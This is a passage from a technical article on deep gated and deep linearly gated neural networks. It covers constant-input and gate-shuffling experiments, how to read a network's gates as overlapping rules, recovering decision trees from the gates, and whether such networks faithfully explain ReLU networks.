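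| Network | Dataset | Image, original order | Constant, original order | Image, shuffled | Constant, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 77.9% |
| DLGN | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| DGN | CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| DLGN | CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 48.0% | 47.5% | 48.4% |

Neither change hurt performance, alone or combined. The shuffled networks did slightly better in seven of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, results for the 23 orders varied by only about half a point around their average, so it's unlikely that any order failed badly.

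However, the gates in these networks were still training, so the gating network could adapt to compensate for whatever order it had been given. An experiment in the 2022 paper prevented this by using fixed learnt gates, as in the 2020 experiments, so that only the weights could adapt.

| Architecture | Dataset | ReLU network | Image, original order | Constant, original order | Image, shuffled | Constant, shuffled |
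|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Four convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The shuffling results are the strongest evidence in either paper against layer-by-layer learning in the weight network. In many of the four-layer orders, the first layer of the weight network received gates from the second, third or fourth layer of a normally trained network, and the weights still learned just as well. When the gates and weights of the large networks trained together, applying both changes lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.9% for VGG-16 and from 93.3% to 92.9% for ResNet-110. ResNet-110 is the only architecture that lost accuracy from shuffling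 in every comparison, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The test was less severe in the large networks than a full shuffle would have been. Their layers have different numbers of filters, so the gates of one block don't fit another, and the order was reversed only within each block. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks of two or three, so no set of gates moved by more than two layers, and three sets stayed where they were. ResNet-110 has three blocks of 36 layers, so some gates moved much further, but they still stayed within their block. Both shuffled networks were DGNs. The shuffling results for DLGNs come from the four-layer network.

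Other tests of the constant input gave small effects in both directions. The small DLGN of Lorik and colleagues did one point worse with a constant input. Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that when the gates came from single-layer linear networks, the weight network did about two points worse with the image than with a constant input. The weight network evidently has little need for the image as input.

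### How much the results rule out

The constant input rules out features built directly from pixels, but the gates still carry information about the image. In the hand-worked network, the weight network always starts from (1, 1). After the first layer of gates, its values are (1, 2) for the input (2, 1) and (0, 2) for the input (1, 2), and the next layer can build on that difference. Lakshminarayanan and Singh anticipated this objection and used shuffling to answer it.

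Shuffling only partly tests whether the weight network learns layer by layer, because each network kept the same gate order through training and testing, so its weights could learn to suit that order. Swapping the gates in the hand-worked example without changing the weights lowers the output for (2, 1) from 6 to 3, even though every overlap stays the same. The kernel describes what a network can learn from a given arrangement of gates, not how a trained network behaves if its gates are later rearranged. The experiments show that the weight network can learn from gates in many different orders, but its layers may still have distinct roles once trained.

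Veit and colleagues came closer to testing that. When they swapped pairs of blocks in a trained ResNet, the error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering, which suggests that the blocks depend only partly on their order. But their VGG network stopped working when they removed a single layer. Both were ordinary ReLU networks. The equivalent test for a DGN or DLGN would be to train it in one order and then swap its gates without retraining.

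The gating network of a DGN keeps its ReLU layers in their normal order, so it could also build complex features layer by layer. It would pass these features on as gates, and the weight network would not need to build them again. All the DGN results are compatible with this possibility. The linear gating network of a DLGN largely rules it out, and a DLGN may be less accurate than a DGN partly because its gating network lacks layered non-linear features.

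Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the results to the kernel, since neither change destroys the correlation between the gates of similar inputs. The theorems behind this explanation assume infinitely wide layers and fixed gates. The experiment with frozen gates does keep the gates fixed, but its layers have at most a few hundred filters. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also say that they did not build a kernel predictor from the NPK, so one can't check whether the trained weight networks make the same predictions as the kernel. The theory correctly predicts that the changes have no effect, but this is a fairly weak test of it.

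Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors argue that capacity alone does not explain their results, even if networks this large can learn almost anything, in any order. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled data. The argument seems right, because capacity explains how a network fits its training images, and these networks also kept their accuracy on new images. The kernel could explain this, but the gates of a trained network also contain much of the information needed to classify an image, so perhaps any reasonable network that receives all of them would do well. Training a classifier on one long list of the same gates, the arrangement that adds layers instead of multiplying them, would help to separate the two explanations.

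In later work, Lakshminarayanan, Lorik and their colleagues take a position between the two accounts. They propose that networks learn non-linear features early in training, while the error is still high, and later combine them linearly. They doubt that networks learn intricate hierarchies, and say that supporters of that view have not shown an example of a network automatically learning the hierarchical features in its data. They also reject the idea that a network is just a kernel method, since that would mean it learns no features. In their test on points around a circle, DLGNs with fixed random gates needed more than 2,000 iterations to bring the loss down to 0.01, many more than DLGNs with trainable gates. If they are right, the path-by-path account with a fixed kernel fits the later stage of training best, after the gates have mostly settled.

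## Reading a trained network, and the limits of the reading

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded from the constant-input and shuffling experiments that looking for meaningful pictures in the hidden layers of the weight network makes no sense. They advise interpreting only the gating network, and making it linear so that it can be interpreted. They call the linear gating network "the only useful source of interpretability in deep networks".

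Lakshminarayanan and colleagues connect this advice to the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that people should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation added afterwards is often a second, simpler model that computes its outputs differently, so it can misrepresent how the original works. They say the DLGN avoids this problem because it rearranges the computations of a ReLU network in a principled way.

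Lakshminarayanan and Singh had earlier described the two linear parts of a DLGN as "mathematically" interpretable (the quotation marks are theirs). The word refers to primal and dual linearity, which describe the form of the equations. A person who wants to predict or correct the network's decisions needs more than that. Rudin's examples of interpretable models include lists of rules short enough to read in full. One can also write a DLGN as a list of rules, but the list is short only if the network is tiny.

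### From weight matrices to rules

Reading a DLGN with hard gates takes three steps:

- Multiply the gating matrices to get $V_\ell = W_\ell \cdots W_1$ for each hidden layer. Each row of $V_\ell$ holds one gate's coefficients on the input. The gate is on in a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.
- For each path, find where all of its gates are on. This region is the intersection of one half-space per hidden layer.
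- Multiply the weights along the path in the weight network to get the path value, which the network adds to its output everywhere in that region.

Paths that differ only in their starting node have the same gates, so one can add their values when the input is constant. The earlier two-hidden-layer example has eight paths, which combine into four rules. One first-layer gate is on when $x_1 > x_2$ and the other when $x_2 > 0$. One second-layer gate is on when $x_1 > 0$ and the other when $3x_2 > 2x_1$.

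| First-layer unit | Second-layer unit | Region | Combined path value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 > 0$ | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Second | First | $x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 > 0$ | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| First | Second | $x_1 > x_2$ and $3x_2 > 2x_1$ | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Second | Second | $x_2 > 0$ and $3x_2 > 2x_1$ | 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2 |

The input (2, 1) satisfies the conditions worth 2 and 4, so its output is 6, as in the layer-by-layer calculation. The input (1, 2) satisfies the conditions worth 4 and −2, so its output is 2.

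These rules describe the network completely, but they overlap, unlike the branches of a decision tree. The input (5, 4) satisfies all four, and its output is 2 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 5. To predict an output, one has to find every rule that applies and add up their values.

The gating network determines the regions, but the output within each one also depends on the weight network. Reversing the signs in $U_3$ would leave every gate unchanged but reverse the sign of every output. The advice to ignore the weight network is reasonable for its hidden-layer outputs, but a reader still needs its path values.

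In a ReLU network, the regions where paths are active are harder to describe. An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, meaning that it has no holes, dents or separate pieces, but a path's region in a ReLU network need not be. Lorik and colleagues built a small ReLU network with one input in which one path is active from 0.5 to 1.5 and again from 2.5 to 3.5. In another of their examples, a path's region shrinks abruptly from half of the plane to a quarter when one weight changes sign, even if the weight barely changes.

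### Where paths become active during training

Lorik and colleagues used these regions to study how gates change during training. They placed inputs on a circle and gave them target values that varied slowly around the top half and quickly around the bottom half. They then trained a ReLU network and a DLGN, each with five layers of 16 units, and counted the active paths that pairs of inputs shared.

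In both networks, many more paths became active for the top half, where the target was easier to fit. This pattern appeared early, when the loss had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.25, and changed little afterwards. Both networks fitted the top half within a few epochs but needed more than 100 for the other half. A DLGN with fixed random gates still produced spurious rapid variation on the top half after 8,000 epochs.

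The path counts alone don't explain where the pattern comes from, but in the DLGN we can look at the gates. Of the four last-layer gates that Lorik and colleagues plotted, three had moved to cover about the top half of the circle. This reading is useful because it traces a difference in the counts to particular half-spaces. We can draw them because the input has only two dimensions.

They conjecture that gradient descent tends to assign paths to the simpler parts of a problem, which they consider a weakness because the harder parts seem to need the paths more. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories. They kept the labels of the first five classes and made the other half of the problem much more complicated by dividing each of its classes into five clusters and randomly assigning the 25 clusters to five labels. In networks with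 five hidden layers of 128 units, more paths were consistently active for the simple half. Repeating the test with the complicated labels on the first five classes instead would help to rule out that the difference comes from the pictures rather than the labels.

### Recovering a decision tree

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the gates move to boundaries that matter for the task. They generated labels with an oblique decision tree, which branches at each node according to whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. Each node's boundary is therefore a hyperplane, like the boundary of a DLGN gate, so the two are directly comparable.

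They measured how well a boundary $f(x) = 0$ separates the labels inside a region $R$ with the local discontinuity coefficient:

$$\gamma(R,f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,E[Y \mid X \in R, f(X) > 0] - E[Y \mid X \in R, f(X) < 0]\,\big|$$

The labels $Y$ are +1 and −1. The coefficient is 1 if the labels change completely at the boundary and 0 if the average label is the same on both sides. In their trees, each node's boundary has a coefficient near 0 over the whole input space but reaches 1 in a suitable smaller region. Standard tree-learning methods fail on these trees because they choose one split at a time, and the correct first split has no apparent benefit on its own. They hypothesize that such local jumps attract the gates during training. Other layers can restrict a path to a region where the jump is large, even if the coefficient is near 0 over the whole input space.

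The main experiment used 30,000 points on a 100-dimensional sphere, labelled by a tree with 15 nodes, and a DLGN with four hidden layers of 20 units. The distance between two hyperplanes was the distance between their unit normal vectors, ignoring sign. For random directions in 100 dimensions, this is typically about 1.4. Before training, the closest gate to each node was between 1.17 and 1.28 away. After training, every node had a gate within 0.10, and 13 gates were within 0.3 of the root.

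This is strong evidence that the gates found the right boundaries, but someone who didn't know the tree would have had more trouble reading the network. The published counts add up to 36 of the 80 gates within 0.3 of some node, so more than half weren't close to any. In a wider DLGN with 400 gates, only 41 were that close. Twenty-seven of those were near the root, and four of the 15 nodes had no gate within 0.3. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent being greedy and pushing many parts of the network towards the same feature. A larger network may therefore be harder to read because it has more irrelevant gates, and may also miss boundaries that a smaller one finds.

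They also used the gates to build a decision tree. They trained a DLGN on all the data, grouped similar gate hyperplanes with a clustering algorithm, and made the centre of the largest cluster the root of the tree. They then split the data at that hyperplane and trained a new DLGN on each half, and continued until a subset was small or contained one class. The results for three synthetic datasets were:

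| Input dimensions | DLGN | Tree built from DLGNs | ReLU network | Kernel method | Best other tree method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 76.5% | 84.9% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| 500 | 65.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 62.3% | 61.3% |

In the first two rows, the tree beats the ReLU network and every existing tree method in the comparison, and its hyperplanes closely match those of the true tree. A full tree with 15 nodes takes one hyperplane from each of 15 separately trained networks, so it isn't a translation of one trained DLGN. The labels came from exactly the kind of boundary a DLGN gate can represent, so the method should do less well on data with curved boundaries. With 500 dimensions, no method learned much, so there was little to extract.

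On 20 real tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, the DLGN scored above the ReLU network on 18, tied on one and lost on one. Against random forests, which average many decision trees, it won nine, tied three and lost eight. The comparison with ReLU networks may favor the DLGN, because Banerjee and colleagues listed 12 times as many combinations of settings to search for it. But the loss of accuracy seen on images doesn't appear here, which makes tabular data the most promising use for a DLGN. These benchmarks measured only accuracy. The paper reports trees only for the synthetic data and doesn't interpret any gates from the real datasets, although a weighted sum of age, income and debt would be much easier to discuss with an expert than a weighted sum of pixels.

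### How many rules a larger network has

The handwritten-digit network described earlier, with four hidden layers of 128 units and about 210 billion paths, would have 512 gates as a DLGN. One can display each gate's coefficients as a 28 × 28 pixel image, and a person could look at all 512. But combining the paths that differ only in their starting pixel still leaves 128⁴, or about 268 million, rules. If half of the gates in each layer are on, nearly 17 million rules apply to a single image, some with positive values and some with negative.

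Lorik and colleagues point out that each path region is simple. Here it has only four conditions, whereas fixing the state of every gate would take 512. Any one rule is therefore easy to read, but the sum of 17 million rules is still hard to follow.

The slides for the 2025 conference talk by Banerjee and colleagues give a partial solution, a formula for the part of the output that passes through one unit. These parts add up to the whole output across the units of a layer. For (5, 4) in the small example, the second-layer units contribute 6 and −1. The digit network would have 128 contributions per layer for each class, which is a manageable number. However, a unit's contribution depends on which gates are on in the other layers, so unlike a fixed rule, it changes from one input to another.

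### Soft gates blur the regions

The rules are exact only for hard gates. With a soft gate, a rule applies partly on both sides near a boundary. For example, with β = 10, a pre-activation of 0.1 gives a gate value of 0.73, and a pre-activation of −0.1 gives 0.27.

The effect can be large. In the small example, the inputs (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) satisfy the same conditions, so the output with hard gates is 6 for both. With soft gates and β = 10, the output is still almost exactly 6 for (2, 1), but it is 3.67 for (0.2, 0.1).

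Lakshminarayanan and colleagues don't mention switching their DLGNs to hard gates for testing, so they probably measured their published accuracies on soft-gated networks. Banerjee and colleagues define the DLGN with hard gates but also train it with soft ones, choosing β from values between 3 and 30.

To read exact rules, one should switch the gates to 0 and 1 after training and measure the accuracy again. If accuracy falls, one can freeze the hard gates and retrain only the weight network, as in the earlier fixed-gate experiments. Switching to hard gates doesn't change their directions, so the comparison with the decision tree's boundaries is still valid.

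### Whether a DLGN explains a ReLU network

With hard gates, the rules read from a DLGN are faithful to that DLGN because they restate its computation. They may not be faithful to a ReLU network, because the DLGN computes a different function and has to be trained separately, even though Lakshminarayanan and Singh call it a rearrangement of a ReLU network.

The 2022 paper's claim of faithfulness is sound only when the DLGN itself makes the predictions. A DLGN trained to explain an existing ReLU network is a second model of the kind that Rudin warns about. Using the DLGN in place of the ReLU network avoids this objection, but the user accepts whatever accuracy is lost in the switch.

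A DLGN could still help explain ReLU networks if both learn in similar ways. Lorik and colleagues hypothesise that they do, and call the DLGN a "faithful surrogate". Their evidence is that the shared-path counts, neural tangent kernels and predictions changed similarly in both networks on the circle problem, and that the two had similar accuracy on small datasets. This supports using DLGNs to generate hypotheses about ReLU networks, but two networks can share these broad patterns while using different features. Banerjee and colleagues were more cautious in their talk. They conjectured that gates move towards jumps in the labels, but only for DLGNs, and left open whether this extends to deep networks in general.

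*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It looks for gated linear networks that reproduce the whole training of a particular ReLU network, with gates supplied from outside, as in a weight network. Such a copy always exists, since it can use the ReLU network's own gates, but it explains little unless there are only a few distinct gating patterns.

Jarvis and colleagues found simple gated networks that copy ReLU networks on small tasks. In one task, a ReLU network had to produce an object's properties in three contexts. A gated network with four pathways matched its loss and outputs throughout training. One pathway was always on, and each of the others was on in two of the three contexts. They also proved that no other gating pattern, apart from trivial rearrangements, would give the same loss curve. None of the ReLU network's units specialised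 in a single context, contrary to what one might guess.

That network had one hidden layer, so its gates already depended linearly on the input. A DLGN differs from a ReLU network only from the second layer on. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the first layer's units stayed on for every data point, so the second layer's gates were still linear in the input, much as in a DLGN. This fits the hypothesis of Lorik and his co-authors, but only for one small task, and the match was looser because training varied from run to run. Jarvis and colleagues also accept that a gated copy with many pathways is as hard to interpret as the original network's neurons. The DLGN has the same difficulty with its millions of rules.

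*The Sign Code* (2026) argues more broadly that in ordinary networks, including ones with smooth activations, the signs of the units are enough to preserve the network's information, and that they dominate its behaviour when one intervenes on them. In a ReLU network these signs are the gates, so this strengthens the case for studying gates, but it doesn't make the gates of a deep ReLU network any easier to describe in terms of the input.

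### Tests with people and on images

No published study seems to have tested whether people can use a DLGN's rules to predict its outputs, find its mistakes or decide when to trust it. The decision-tree experiments come closest to testing usefulness, but in them an algorithm read the network, and the researchers knew the correct answer.

There is also little evidence on images. The Fashion-MNIST experiment counted active paths in a fully connected network and didn't examine what individual gates responded to. The published work doesn't catalogue the gate filters of the convolutional DLGNs behind the main accuracy results, or explain any single classification they made. One could start by multiplying out the filters, since a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position and so has far fewer filters than gates. The next step could be to remove or alter a gate and check whether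 the predictions change as its filter suggests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues left this kind of "domain specific understanding of DLGNs" to other researchers.
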